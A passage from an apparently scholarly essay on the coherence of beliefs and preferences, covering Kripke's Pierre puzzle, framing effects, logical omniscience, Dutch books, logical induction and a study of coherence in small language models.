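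Desires can conflict in the same way. In Colin McGinn's essay *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, Pierre reads a French book that is mainly about Kensington and wants to visit London, then reads an English book that is mainly about Hackney and wants not to visit it. To turn this into a conflict of preferences, suppose again that he ranks Londres above Lyon and Lyon above London. If we list the options by city, he prefers London to Lyon and Lyon to London. A trader could profit from this. Pierre holds a ticket to London, pays 1 to swap it for a ticket to Lyon, and pays another 1 to swap that for a ticket to "Londres". He has paid 2 for the trip he started with. The trader has to know, as Pierre does not, that the two names refer to one city. If they had referred to two cities, Pierre would have gained from both trades. The philosopher Anna Mahtani builds a test of incoherence on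 reinterpretations of this kind.

### An excused conflict or no conflict

Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, accepts that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. Holding such beliefs normally violates even very lenient standards, but Salmon thinks Pierre's circumstances excuse him completely. He argues that people who sincerely agree to a sentence do so because they believe what they take it to mean. Pierre understands "Londres est jolie" correctly and sincerely agrees to it, so he believes that London is pretty. Salmon rejects only the converse principle, that people who are willing to reveal their opinions will agree to any sentence that expresses something they believe. Pierre won't agree to "Londres n'est pas jolie", although he believes that London is not pretty.

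On Salmon's view, Pierre is mistaken about what he believes. People who think carefully about whether they believe something are normally right when they conclude that they do. They are less reliable when they conclude that they do not, because they may believe the same thing in another form.

*Illogical Belief* (Salmon 1989) uses the word "guises" for the different ways a person can take the same thing. To believe something is to agree to it under at least one guise, and a person can do that while withholding agreement under another. A fully rational person can hold conflicting attitudes to one thing, but only by taking it under two different guises. Lois Lane, who does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman, believes on this account that Superman is not Superman. We can extend the account to preferences. If she would rather have dinner with Superman than with Clark Kent, she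 prefers dinner with one man to dinner with that same man, though her reasoning is not at fault.

The other main reply is that Pierre's attitudes have different objects and so do not conflict. Jacobson-Horowitz (2005), in *Disquotation and Proper Names*, draws on Brian Loar, who changes the story so that Pierre likes his part of London and says in English that London is pretty. Loar thinks Pierre would then have two beliefs, as different in content as the beliefs that Paris is pretty and that Rio is pretty. Likewise, in the original story, one belief is not the negation of the other. Jacobson-Horowitz argues that ordinary reports hide this because they reflect only which city a name refers to. David Lewis reaches a similar result differently. According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, he accepts both reports as true but denies that Pierre believes the proposition that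 either English sentence expresses.

Neither Salmon nor Loar gives us a reason to call Pierre irrational, but they disagree about whether his set of attitudes is defective. If Pierre saw a map, Salmon would say that he had discovered a conflict he already had. Loar would say that there was no contradiction to discover, and that the map gave Pierre his first reason to treat the two cities as one. The ticket trades do not settle this disagreement. An evaluator needs separate entries for Londres and London to predict which ticket Pierre will buy, but only one entry to work out where he will end up.

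Goldstein, in *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, finds it unhelpful to say, as Salmon does, that Pierre contradicts himself through no fault of his own. Someone who learns that two of their beliefs conflict usually gives up the weaker one. Goldstein thinks Pierre would probably give up both and smile at himself, because he would realise that magazine pictures and a few shabby streets were not enough to judge a whole city. This criticism may be fair, but it applies equally to his neighbours, who formed their opinion of London from the same shabby streets and have no conflicting beliefs. It therefore concerns how well Pierre's beliefs fit the evidence rather than whether they are consistent with each other.

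### Knowing that two descriptions match

Other people rank an outcome differently under two descriptions, although nothing prevents them from seeing that both describe the same outcome. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) discusses a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead.

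| | Surgery | Radiation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alive after treatment, after one year, after five years | 90, 68, 34 | 100, 77, 22 |
| Dead after treatment, after one year, after five years | 10, 32, 66 | 0, 23, 78 |

Of the people who read about survival, 18 per cent preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read about deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 people in every 100 would have changed their answer with the wording. We cannot tell which people, because each wording was given to a different group.

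Most of them could have found the equivalence by subtracting each number from 100, so they are more like the shopper with two rankings on facing pages of a notebook than like Pierre. A patient who has done the subtraction might say that she knows the two rows describe the same operation, but still prefers surgery as the first row describes it to surgery as the second row does. Unlike Pierre, who would have been helped by a map, she already has all the information.

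She might mean that the second row frightens her and that she would rather not spend the evening before the operation thinking about it. In that case she is ranking two different evenings, and her preference is coherent. If she insists that she cares only about the operation, she knowingly prefers it to itself. It is hard to see what a coherence requirement could forbid if it permits that. So we have to find out what she is comparing before we can criticise her.

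### What the chooser is choosing

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can never tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something other than the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Two statements can contradict each other whatever the speaker wants, but taking an orange on Monday and leaving one on Tuesday is not a contradiction in that sense.

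Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells one of Sen's examples. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple, but between the two apples you politely take the small one. An observer who records only the fruit sees a preference cycle, while one who knows about manners sees that you like the big apple best and the small apple least, but don't take the larger of two apples when a friend will get the other.

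Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, agrees that an evaluator has to look beyond choices to motives. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, respond by building norms into the theory of choice. A choice can then be consistent given a norm if it is the best of the options that the norm allows. If the norm rules out the big apple, the small apple is the best fruit you may take, so choosing it can be consistent.

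We can get the same result by describing the options in more detail. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home when he could be in the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle if staying at home is one option, but if we divide it into "staying at home" and "staying at home like a coward", he has a simple ranking with the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

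But anyone can remove a cycle this way. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Herb, an investor who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different options. He then ranks the first above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above the second, with no cycle. The same move splits Ines's beach into two options. If agents or their defenders may distinguish options as finely as they like, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices.

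In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. He regards this rule as equivalent to allowing any distinction but requiring people to be indifferent between outcomes that differ without a justifier. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, staying at home is worse when Maurice does it out of cowardice, so he has a justifier. Herb has none, because his return on Fiat shares is the same whatever else was on offer.

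This gives transitivity some content again, but it makes coherence depend on the merits of the agent's attitudes, which a coherence requirement was supposed to set aside. On Broome's account, we can't apply transitivity until we have decided which differences between options are worth caring about. Two evaluators who agree about everything Maurice does may disagree about whether he is incoherent, because one of them thinks there is nothing wrong with cowardice.

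It can also be hard to say what counts as a justifier. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit some. If feeling silly makes the day worse, he has a justifier. But then it is unclear why Herb's hatred of holding Fiat shares when he could have had Volkswagen would not also count. Filipović concludes that no such rule will work and suggests that transitivity applies in some areas of choice but not others.

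James Dreier tries to avoid judging the merits by asking what the agent cares about. We ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because of how the two options are related. Dreier counts him as irrational if he simply had not noticed that his preferences form a cycle, or noticed and did not care. Failing to notice a cycle is therefore no excuse, and Ines would fail the test unless she cares which holiday she turned down. Maurice must also compare mountaineering with staying at home as it would be if Rome were the alternative, a choice nobody could ever offer him. Mamou objects that someone else might make the same three choices because going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's, but this comparison clears only him. Dreier could add more comparisons, but agents would then have to work through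 all of them before calling themselves rational.

It is also unclear whether Pierre's preferences are inconsistent under Broome's rule. The name on a ticket makes no difference to how good the trip is, so if justifiers are facts about the outcome, Londres and London are one option and Pierre's preferences conflict. If a justifier is anything that makes a preference rational given what the agent knows, Londres and London are two options and his preferences are coherent. Broome ties justifiers to the goodness of outcomes, which favours the first reading, but that reading was designed for people like Maurice, who know which outcome they are getting.

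### An agent that chooses among descriptions

In Leonard Savage's standard theory, an agent ranks acts, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Two descriptions of the same function count as one act. Blume and colleagues start from what the agent understands, so in their model the agent ranks the descriptions themselves, which are simple programs. A program is either a basic action, such as "have surgery", or an instruction of the form "if t then a else b", where t is a yes-or-no test and a and b are programs.

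The agent also has a theory, which is the set of tests it assumes are true. Two programs are equivalent for the agent if they amount to the same function in every case consistent with its theory.

Suppose L is the test "90 out of 100 patients live" and D is the test "10 out of 100 patients die". One program is "if L then surgery else radiation", and another is "if D then surgery else radiation". An agent with no view about how L and D are related has to allow for four cases. The credences in this table are invented.

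| Case | Credence | Program with L | Program with D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L and D | 0.5 | surgery | surgery |
| L but not D | 0.3 | surgery | radiation |
| D but not L | 0.1 | radiation | surgery |
| neither | 0.1 | radiation | radiation |

If surgery has a utility of 1 and radiation a utility of 0, the first program has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the second 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the agent prefers the first. The agent's preference is coherent given its theory, even though an evaluator who can subtract knows that the two middle cases are impossible and that the programs never differ.

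Adding "L if and only if D" to the theory rules out the middle cases. The programs give the same treatment in both remaining cases, so the agent has to be indifferent between them. Blume and colleagues derive this from an axiom called cancellation. In its simplest form, the axiom applies to two lists of the same options in different orders, such as A, B, C and B, C, A. If each option on the first list except the last is at least as good as the option in the same position on the second, then the last option on the second list must be at least as good as the last option on the first. In this example, if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. For programs, the axiom compares the lists case by case, based only on what each program does. If two programs do the same thing in every case, each must be at least as good as the other.

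The model treats Pierre differently from the patient who has done the subtraction. Nothing in Pierre's theory links "Londres" to "London", so he may rank Lyon between them. The patient's theory links the two descriptions of surgery, so she may not rank surgery above itself. But if Pierre prefers Londres to Lyon, Lyon to Nice and Nice to Londres, he violates cancellation whatever his theory contains. This gives the model an advantage over unlimited redescription, which would excuse this cycle too.

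The evaluator still has to determine what the agent's theory is. If the evaluator may delete any assumption that the agent's choices conflict with, no effect of wording will count against the agent. The evaluator therefore needs separate evidence, for example from asking the agent whether the two numbers mean the same thing. Researchers who reword a prompt for a language model face the same problem. It is also unclear what to say about people who know that 100 minus 90 is 10 but do not think of it while choosing. Blume and colleagues interpret the cancer experiment as showing that some people lack a theory on which the two descriptions are equivalent. That describes their choices well enough, but it treats someone who failed to do an easy subtraction in the same way as someone who, like Pierre, could not have found the link by thinking.

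### The same options with different information

Even if everyone agrees on what the options are, an agent's choices can form a cycle because the agent knew different things at each choice. Suppose a buyer is comparing three cars, A, B and C. Each has a score for price, safety and speed, where higher is better, and a car's utility to the buyer is the sum of its scores.

| | Price | Safety | Speed | Total |
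| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The buyer sees only one column at a time and expects every unseen score to be m. A salesperson first asks the buyer to choose between A and B, showing only their prices. A has an expected utility of 2 + 2m and B has 1 + 2m, so the buyer picks A. For B and C, the salesperson shows only safety. B has an expected utility of 2 + 2m and C has 1 + 2m, so the buyer picks B. For C and A, the salesperson shows only speed, and the buyer picks C by the same margin.

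The buyer has chosen A over B, B over C and C over A, and has maximised expected utility every time, but never had a preference cycle. Someone who saw all the prices would rank the cars A, B, C. Someone who saw all the safety scores would rank them B, C, A, and someone who saw all the speeds would rank them C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when an observer takes one comparison from each. If the buyer saw the whole table, they would be indifferent among all three.

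We can also explain this by how the options are described. The buyer chose A when it was a car with a price score of 2 and two unknown scores, and rejected it when it was a car with a speed score of 1 and two unknown scores. The first prospect is worth 1 more than the second, so it is rational to prefer it. Unlike Herb's two kinds of Fiat shares, these prospects differ in something the buyer has good reason to care about. For the same reason, the nurse could not have inferred a preference cycle from Ines's answers if she had shown Ines a different page of the brochure with each pair of holidays.

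A trader could exploit the buyer if the buyer forgets the scores already shown. Suppose the buyer owns A, expects each unseen score to be 1, and will pay a small fee for an improvement. After seeing the speeds, the buyer pays to exchange A for C. The trader then shows the safety scores of C and B. A buyer who remembers the speeds expects C to total 4, with 2 for speed, 1 for safety and an expected 1 for price. B also comes to 4, with 2 for safety and an expected 1 for each of its other scores, so the buyer keeps C and the trading stops. A buyer who has forgotten the speeds expects only 3 from C, so this buyer pays to exchange C for B, then pays a third time to get A back. The loss results from the buyer's poor memory and the trader's control over what is revealed, not from cyclic preferences.

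Another buyer might give the same three answers but have a real preference cycle. Suppose this buyer prefers whichever car wins on more scores. When only one score is visible, the buyer picks the car that does better on it. But when the whole table is visible, A beats B on price and speed, B beats C on price and safety, and C beats A on safety and speed. An evaluator cannot tell from the three original choices which buyer made them. To find out, the evaluator could show each buyer the full table and ask for a small fee to exchange one car for another. The buyer who adds up the scores would refuse every exchange, while the buyer who counts wins would pay to exchange A for C, C for B and B for A.

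## Inconsistencies that are too hard to work out

Nora plans weddings. A colleague tells her that he has seated 40 guests at three tables, with no two feuding guests at the same table. Nora has the full list of feuds but no idea who sits where. For each guest, she has a credence of 1/3 that the guest is at any given table, and she is certain that no feuding pair shares a table. Unlike Pierre, she knows who everyone is, and unlike Ines, she has everything written down on one sheet of paper. But suppose there are so many feuds that no seating at three tables could separate every feuding pair. Then Nora is certain of something impossible, and her credences are incoherent. There are about 12 billion billion ways to assign 40 guests to three tables, so she cannot check them all.

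### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory makes no allowance for Nora's difficulty, because one of its axioms gives every logical truth a probability of 1. As Smithies (2015) explains in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, an agent who satisfies the axioms is certain of all logical truths, is equally confident of any two equivalent claims, and is at least as confident of whatever follows from a claim as of the claim itself. Philosophers call such an agent logically omniscient.

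*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the demand with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A claim cannot be less probable than something that implies it, so a coherent agent has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The paper distinguishes uncertainty about the digit from ordinary uncertainty. If you did not see how a coin landed, no amount of thinking will tell you. But if you know what program a computer is running and have not worked out what it will print, you can find out by thinking for longer. Pierre's uncertainty is like the coin case, and Nora's is like the program case.

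The Dutch book argument requires the same thing. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with noticing that de Finetti's bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. Someone who has proved that no peaceful seating exists could charge Nora 100 for a bet that pays 100 if her colleague kept every feuding pair apart. She would think the price fair but would be certain to lose her 100.

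### How hard the checking is

Someone's credences in a set of logically independent statements are coherent if we can divide a total weight of 1 among all the combinations of true and false so that the credence in each statement equals the total weight of the combinations where it is true. Two statements have four combinations. Thirty have 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, and each further statement doubles the number.

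There are cleverer methods than checking every combination, but Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for any problem in this large family. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is NP-complete even if each statement involves at most two basic claims, such as "either this or that". It is easy to check whether statements this simple could all be true together, but the problem becomes hard when people can be unsure of some of them.

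Their proof uses the problem of colouring a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match, which is Nora's seating problem in another form. If her credences are coherent, at least one seating has a positive weight. Everything she is certain of must be true in that seating, so it keeps all the feuding pairs apart. Conversely, if such a seating exists, moving each table's guests to the next table gives a second one, and moving them again gives a third. Giving each of the three seatings a weight of 1/3 puts every guest at every table with probability 1/3. So her credences, which look as cautious as possible, are coherent exactly when the seating problem has a solution.

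If the problem has a solution, anyone who finds it can convince the agent in a few minutes, but there may be no short way to show her that it has none. A bookmaker can have the same trouble. To be sure that a complicated set of bets wins, he has to find the combination of facts that would cost him most, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues point out that this search is also NP-complete.

These results concern the worst cases, and other cases can be easier. Nora might notice four guests who are all feuding with one another, which would settle the matter at once. There is also a fast method when each statement links at most two basic claims and the links never form a loop. Whether a conflict is too hard to find also depends on the agent, since a computer can check a billion combinations and a person can't.

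### Listed preferences and preferences over combinations

Preference cycles among listed options are much easier to find. The agent writes down each option and the options it beats, then repeatedly crosses out any option that no remaining option beats. If every option gets crossed out, the order of crossing out is a ranking that fits the preferences. If the agent gets stuck, every remaining option is beaten by another remaining one. The agent can then start with any of them and keep moving to an option that beats the current one. This must eventually lead back to an option already visited, which completes a cycle.

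Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs. A computer can search that many in moments, and Ines has only three pairs. If an agent cannot find a cycle of this sort, it is usually because it cannot see the comparisons together, not because the search is difficult.

This changes when the options are combinations of many items. Suppose a traveller chooses among holiday packages by four rules of thumb. If there is a pool, she wants a beach too. If there is no pool, she would rather not have a beach. If there is no beach, she wants a pool. If there is a beach, she would rather not have a pool. Each rule compares packages that differ in one respect, and none of them sounds odd. But together they form a cycle, because she prefers pool and beach to pool only, pool only to neither, neither to beach only, and beach only to pool and beach.

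With two features there are four packages, so she can find the cycle by hand. With 30 features there are over a billion, and she can know all her rules without being able to list the preferences they produce. An experimenter who has recorded 200 of her choices can still search those quickly, but would learn little about her other preferences from finding no cycle among them.

### Ideals that nobody meets

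Smithies accepts that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience and that no human is capable of it. Part of the argument for this requirement is an example by David Christensen. Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is close to her and that being near one is dangerous for anyone, but she never connects the two facts. Cherry also knows that people near cubs are in danger, but doesn't know where Kelly is. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. An agent who never made a mistake like Kelly's would miss no logical consequence of anything, but could still lack factual knowledge, such as where all the bears are.

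One objection is that this treats logical and factual ignorance too differently. According to Daniel Garber, not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has. The bear example does not fully answer the objection, because Kelly missed something obvious, and it is not obvious which number is the smallest prime above a million.

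Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that we can weaken the requirement but not drop it. It would be very odd to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. In general, people should be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that entails it. In classical logic every claim entails every logical truth, so they should be at least as confident of a logical truth as of anything else. We can limit this requirement to truths that are obvious enough for the agent. But if we drop it altogether, we lose other requirements we wanted to keep. If it can be rational to have a credence of only 0.9 in the claim that Socrates is mortal if all humans are, it can also be rational to have a credence of 0.6 that all humans are mortal and 0.5 that Socrates is.

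Titelbaum takes no position on whether the requirement should be limited to obvious truths. Nora may satisfy the requirement if it has that limit, but otherwise she violates it, though Titelbaum evaluates her state of mind rather than Nora herself.

Smithies separates two senses in which people ought to be rational. In a thin sense, they ought to meet the ideal whether or not they can. In a thick sense, which is tied to praise and blame, they ought only to do as well as their capacities allow. What a person ought to do can differ between the two senses. In another of Christensen's examples, someone has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times. An ideal agent would bet a house against a nickel that the proof is correct, but a person who knows how often people make mistakes should turn the bet down. On Smithies's distinction, Nora falls short only in the thin sense,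 which is close to saying that she has an excuse.

### Requirements that depend on what the agent knows

Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the axioms should hold people only to the logic they know. You would have to be certain of a logical truth only once you know that it is one, and your credence in "A or B" would have to equal the sum of your credences in A and in B only once you know that A and B exclude each other. On this view, Nora violates no axiom until she learns that the seating is impossible. The person who thought their neighbour more likely to be a chess-playing teacher than a teacher is still at fault, because they knew that every chess-playing teacher is a teacher, even though they had never learned the rule about combinations.

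This fits ordinary judgments about Nora, but it may be too lenient in other cases. Kelly does not know that she is in danger, and if she has never considered whether her two beliefs imply it, she seems not to be irrational on Hacking's version. To count her as irrational, we would have to say that she already knows what she would see at once if she considered the question.

Garrabrant and colleagues also object that relaxing the axioms until someone has found a proof leaves open what credences people should have before then. Someone who is almost sure that a very distant digit of π is a 9 may be breaking none of the relaxed rules. But we would not trust their reasoning, since about one digit in ten is a 9 and they have nothing else to go on.

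### Degrees of incoherence

In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2018) argues that people who cannot be perfectly coherent are still better off being less incoherent, because their credences will generally be more accurate and better at guiding action. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of the book, contrasts goods like a dream job, where the second-best candidate gets nothing, with goods that bring more benefit the closer one gets to them. Staffel thinks coherence is the second kind of good.

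In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek works through the case of Joshua, who has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. A trader can buy from him, for 0.2 each, a bet that pays 1 on heads and a bet that pays 1 on tails. Joshua receives 0.4 and has to pay out 1, so he loses 0.6 on two bets, or 0.3 per unit staked. If he raises both credences to 0.3, his sure loss per unit staked falls to 0.2, and at 0.5 it disappears. His credences also become more accurate however the coin lands. Measured by squared distance from the truth, as in Anna's case, his total inaccuracy falls from 0.68 to 0.58 and then to 0.5.

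But suppose Joshua knows that the coin is biased and has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He can choose an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, or one that pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. With a credence of 0.2 in heads, he takes the riskier option, which is worth 4.6 on average given the bias. If he moves that credence to 0.5, he takes the safer one, which is worth only 3.8. The change makes him harder to exploit but leads him to a worse choice. He should instead have kept his credence in heads and raised his credence in tails to 0.8. Konek concludes that freedom from Dutch books is a poor measure of how useful credences are. Konek keeps Staffel's strategy but measures how well credences guide choices.

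Staffel's earlier paper, *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015), compares several ways to measure incoherence, including the size of the sure loss and the distance to the nearest coherent credences. None of these makes Nora's problem easier. Computing any of them exactly is at least as hard as finding out whether she is incoherent, because the result would show whether her incoherence is zero.

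An agent can also come close to the ideal credences by luck. Smithies imagines a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that the agent can only guess which are which. Someone who happened to guess right and became very confident would be closer to the ideal credences than someone with a credence of 0.5 in each. But 0.5 is the more reasonable credence, because the other person's confidence rests on guesswork. Smithies therefore thinks that how well someone approximates the ideal depends on how well they reason, not on how close their credences are to the ideal ones.

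### Traders with limited computing power

Another response keeps the Dutch book argument but limits the bookmaker. Zollman and Dorst do so by requiring that the bookmaker share the agent's limits, while Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bookmaker's computing time. Their logical induction criterion works as follows:

1. A slow process publishes proved statements, and its list grows every day.
2. Each day the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement, equal to its credence. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true.
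3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Only traders whose strategies a computer can work out efficiently count, which means roughly that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. A trader exploits the agent if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit over time while its possible losses stay limited. Only outcomes that the published statements have not yet ruled out count as possible.
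5. The agent satisfies the criterion if no such trader exploits it.

Unlike de Finetti's bookmaker, who could use any logical fact, these traders profit only from patterns they can find efficiently and use repeatedly. If the agent's price for some statement kept swinging between 0.3 and 0.6 forever, a trader could make unlimited money by buying at the low price and selling at the high one, so the agent's prices have to settle down. If nobody can predict distant digits of π efficiently, the agent has to learn to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable agent can satisfy the criterion, and that its credences become coherent in the limit.

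If Nora planned weddings forever, the criterion would require her to learn to spot lists with four guests who are all feuding, because a trader can check for such groups efficiently. But it doesn't settle whether she is irrational about this wedding. A trader can make only a limited profit in any finite number of days, so an agent could have absurd credences for a million days and still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it wastes computing resources and may take a very long time to reach good credences.

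Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proposes a test for credences at a single time that limits how many related statements a trader may bet on at once. Suppose a detective is certain that exactly one of three suspects is guilty but has a credence of 0.5 in the guilt of each. A trader who may bet on only two suspects can't exploit this, because the two credences add up to 1. If the trader may bet on all three, he can sell the detective a bet on each suspect that costs 50 and pays 100 if that suspect is guilty. He collects 150 and pays out 100, for a sure profit of 50 on total stakes of 300, or about 0.17 per unit staked.

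For any fixed limit on the number of statements, a computer can check in reasonable time whether such a trader could make a sure profit above a given amount. Without a limit, the problem is NP-complete again. Dragonevskiy defines a language model's understanding of a set of words by how large a group of statements the model can handle without allowing a trader more than a small sure profit. Calling this "understanding" is contentious, since someone can have coherent credences about a subject and be wrong about all of it. But as a standard of coherence, it makes clear exactly which conflicts count against an agent.

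Dragonevskiy tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 600 groups of related statements. When all the questions used the same format, the median profit a trader could guarantee was at most 0.024 per unit staked, below the 0.05 that Dragonevskiy had set in advance as the smallest profit that would matter. When the trader could combine answers to a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question about the same statement, the average guaranteed profit was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. Anyone who saw the two answers together could work out these conflicts just by comparing two numbers.

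The low figures within a format are also less impressive than they look. The largest model was almost completely certain of most of its answers, including many it had no good grounds for, and a model that gives a statement a credence of 1 and its negation 0 is coherent even if the statement is false. When Dragonevskiy trained a model to avoid sure losses, half of the runs went wrong. In some, the model gave everything a credence of 0.5, which is coherent but useless. Adding a reward for accuracy on known facts largely solved this. It brought the median sure loss on statements and their negations to 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for a model trained only to answer factual questions, and accuracy was slightly higher.

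### Knowing that there is a mistake somewhere

Nora doesn't know that her credences conflict, but other people know that their own beliefs are inconsistent and can't tell where. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson introduced in 1965, an author believes every claim in a book and also believes that the book contains an error. *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?* (Littlejohn 2024) presents a version in which your friends each write an interesting fact in your visitor's book. You have good grounds to believe each entry, including the last, which says that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. You know that your beliefs can't all be true.

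Littlejohn thinks it can be rational to keep all of them. Rejecting the last entry would be dogmatic, and rejecting a few of the others would be arbitrary. You cannot be expected to reject only the false one, since you don't know which it is, and rejecting everything would be far too sceptical.

Some philosophers avoid the conflict by treating a belief as a best guess at the answer to a particular question. If Venus Williams has a 40 per cent chance of winning a tournament and nobody else has more than 10, "Venus" is the best answer to "Who will win?" and "no" is the best answer to "Will Venus win?". On this view the two answers don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Littlejohn objects that a best guess is too weak to be the kind of belief that makes people pleased or angry. Knowing only that Venus was the most likely winner doesn't make a fan pleased that she has won.

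The visitor's book need not involve incoherent credences. Suppose it has 100 entries, each with a 97 per cent chance of being true, and errors are independent. The chance that at least one entry is false is then about 95 per cent. No bookmaker can exploit someone with exactly these credences. But it would be a mistake to treat the entries as certain when combining them, or to bet much on the whole book being true. If an argument needs ten of the entries, the chance that all ten are true is only 74 per cent.

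It is harder to know what to do if your credences themselves conflict somewhere. Lowering all of them is no remedy, since Joshua's were incoherent because they were too low. You also have to keep responding to new evidence in the meantime, and the standard rule for revising credences is not defined for incoherent ones. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) extend one of the main arguments for the rule to find a property that plans for revising credences should have whether or not the agent starts out coherent. So an agent need not find every conflict before it can respond sensibly to evidence. According to Konek, Staffel also holds that whether looking for conflicts is worth the effort depends on the circumstances, since people may have better uses for their time.

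Someone who knows that there is a cycle among their listed preferences has less reason to put off looking for it, because they can find it by crossing out options. The traveller with 30 features to consider may never find hers, but if she keeps a record of her trades and refuses to pay for any package she has already given up, a trader cannot lead her round the same cycle repeatedly. She would still be vulnerable to Gustafsson's other sequence of offers, in which she pays at the start to keep what she has.

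## What the evaluator may know when exposing an inconsistency

A doctor has three drugs to choose from. Drug A would relieve the patient's condition without curing it, which is worth 90. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient, which is worth 100, and the other would kill the patient, which is worth 0. The doctor thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure. B and C are each worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 on average, so she prescribes A.

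The philosopher Frank Jackson used a case like this to distinguish the best option from the rational choice. An observer who knows that B is the cure can truly say that B is the best drug, but the doctor would be reckless to prescribe it. The rational choice for her is A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three.

The observer could make her look inconsistent by saying that she wants her patient to have the best drug, that B is the best drug, and that she prefers A to B. But the second statement reports what the observer knows, not what she believes or wants. Her preference for a certain 90 over an even chance of 100 or 0 is consistent with everything else she wants.

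An evaluator clearly should not use facts about the drugs that the doctor lacks. It is harder to say whether an evaluator may use facts about an agent's own attitudes that the agent lacks. Coherence depends on how attitudes fit together, so the evaluator has to know the attitudes to judge it. But agents can be as ignorant of their own attitudes as the doctor is of the drugs. For example, the nurse knows all three of Ines's preferences, while Ines can think about only one pair of holidays at a time.

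### The bookmaker who has seen the coin

*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) describes Betty, who knows that someone has tossed a fair coin but has not seen how it landed. She pays £0.50 for a bet that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. Now suppose the bookmaker has looked at the coin. If it landed tails, he sells her this bet. If it landed heads, he sells her a bet on tails at the same price. Betty thinks both bets are fair, but she loses £0.50 however the coin landed.

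The same trick works on anyone who is unsure of anything. Suppose an agent's credence in some claim is p, which is more than 0 and less than 1, and a bet on the claim pays 1 if it is true. A bookmaker who knows the claim is false sells the agent the bet for p, and the agent loses p. If he knows the claim is true, he buys the bet from the agent for p, and the agent loses 1 − p. Only someone certain of every truth could avoid such losses, so if the losses revealed incoherence, being coherent would require knowing everything.

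Under the equal-information condition, a Dutch book or money pump shows incoherence only if the exploiter knows no more than the agent. The bookmaker must also be ignorant of the future. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in the morning that rain will stop the cricket, and 0.75 at lunchtime because storm clouds have gathered. A bookmaker who knew in the morning that this would happen could buy a bet from her at £0.50 and sell it back at £0.75. She would lose £0.25 just because she responded to new evidence. Mahtani therefore lets the bookmaker know the agent's present credences, but gives him no special access to her future ones.

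### Charlotte's uncertainty about her own credence

A bookmaker has to know something about the agent's mind to choose the bets. Mahtani pictures him with a "credence spreadsheet", which lists claims alongside the agent's credence in each. On the usual understanding of Dutch books, he knows nothing else about the world. The agent is incoherent if he can use the spreadsheet to find bets that she will accept and that are certain to lose her money.

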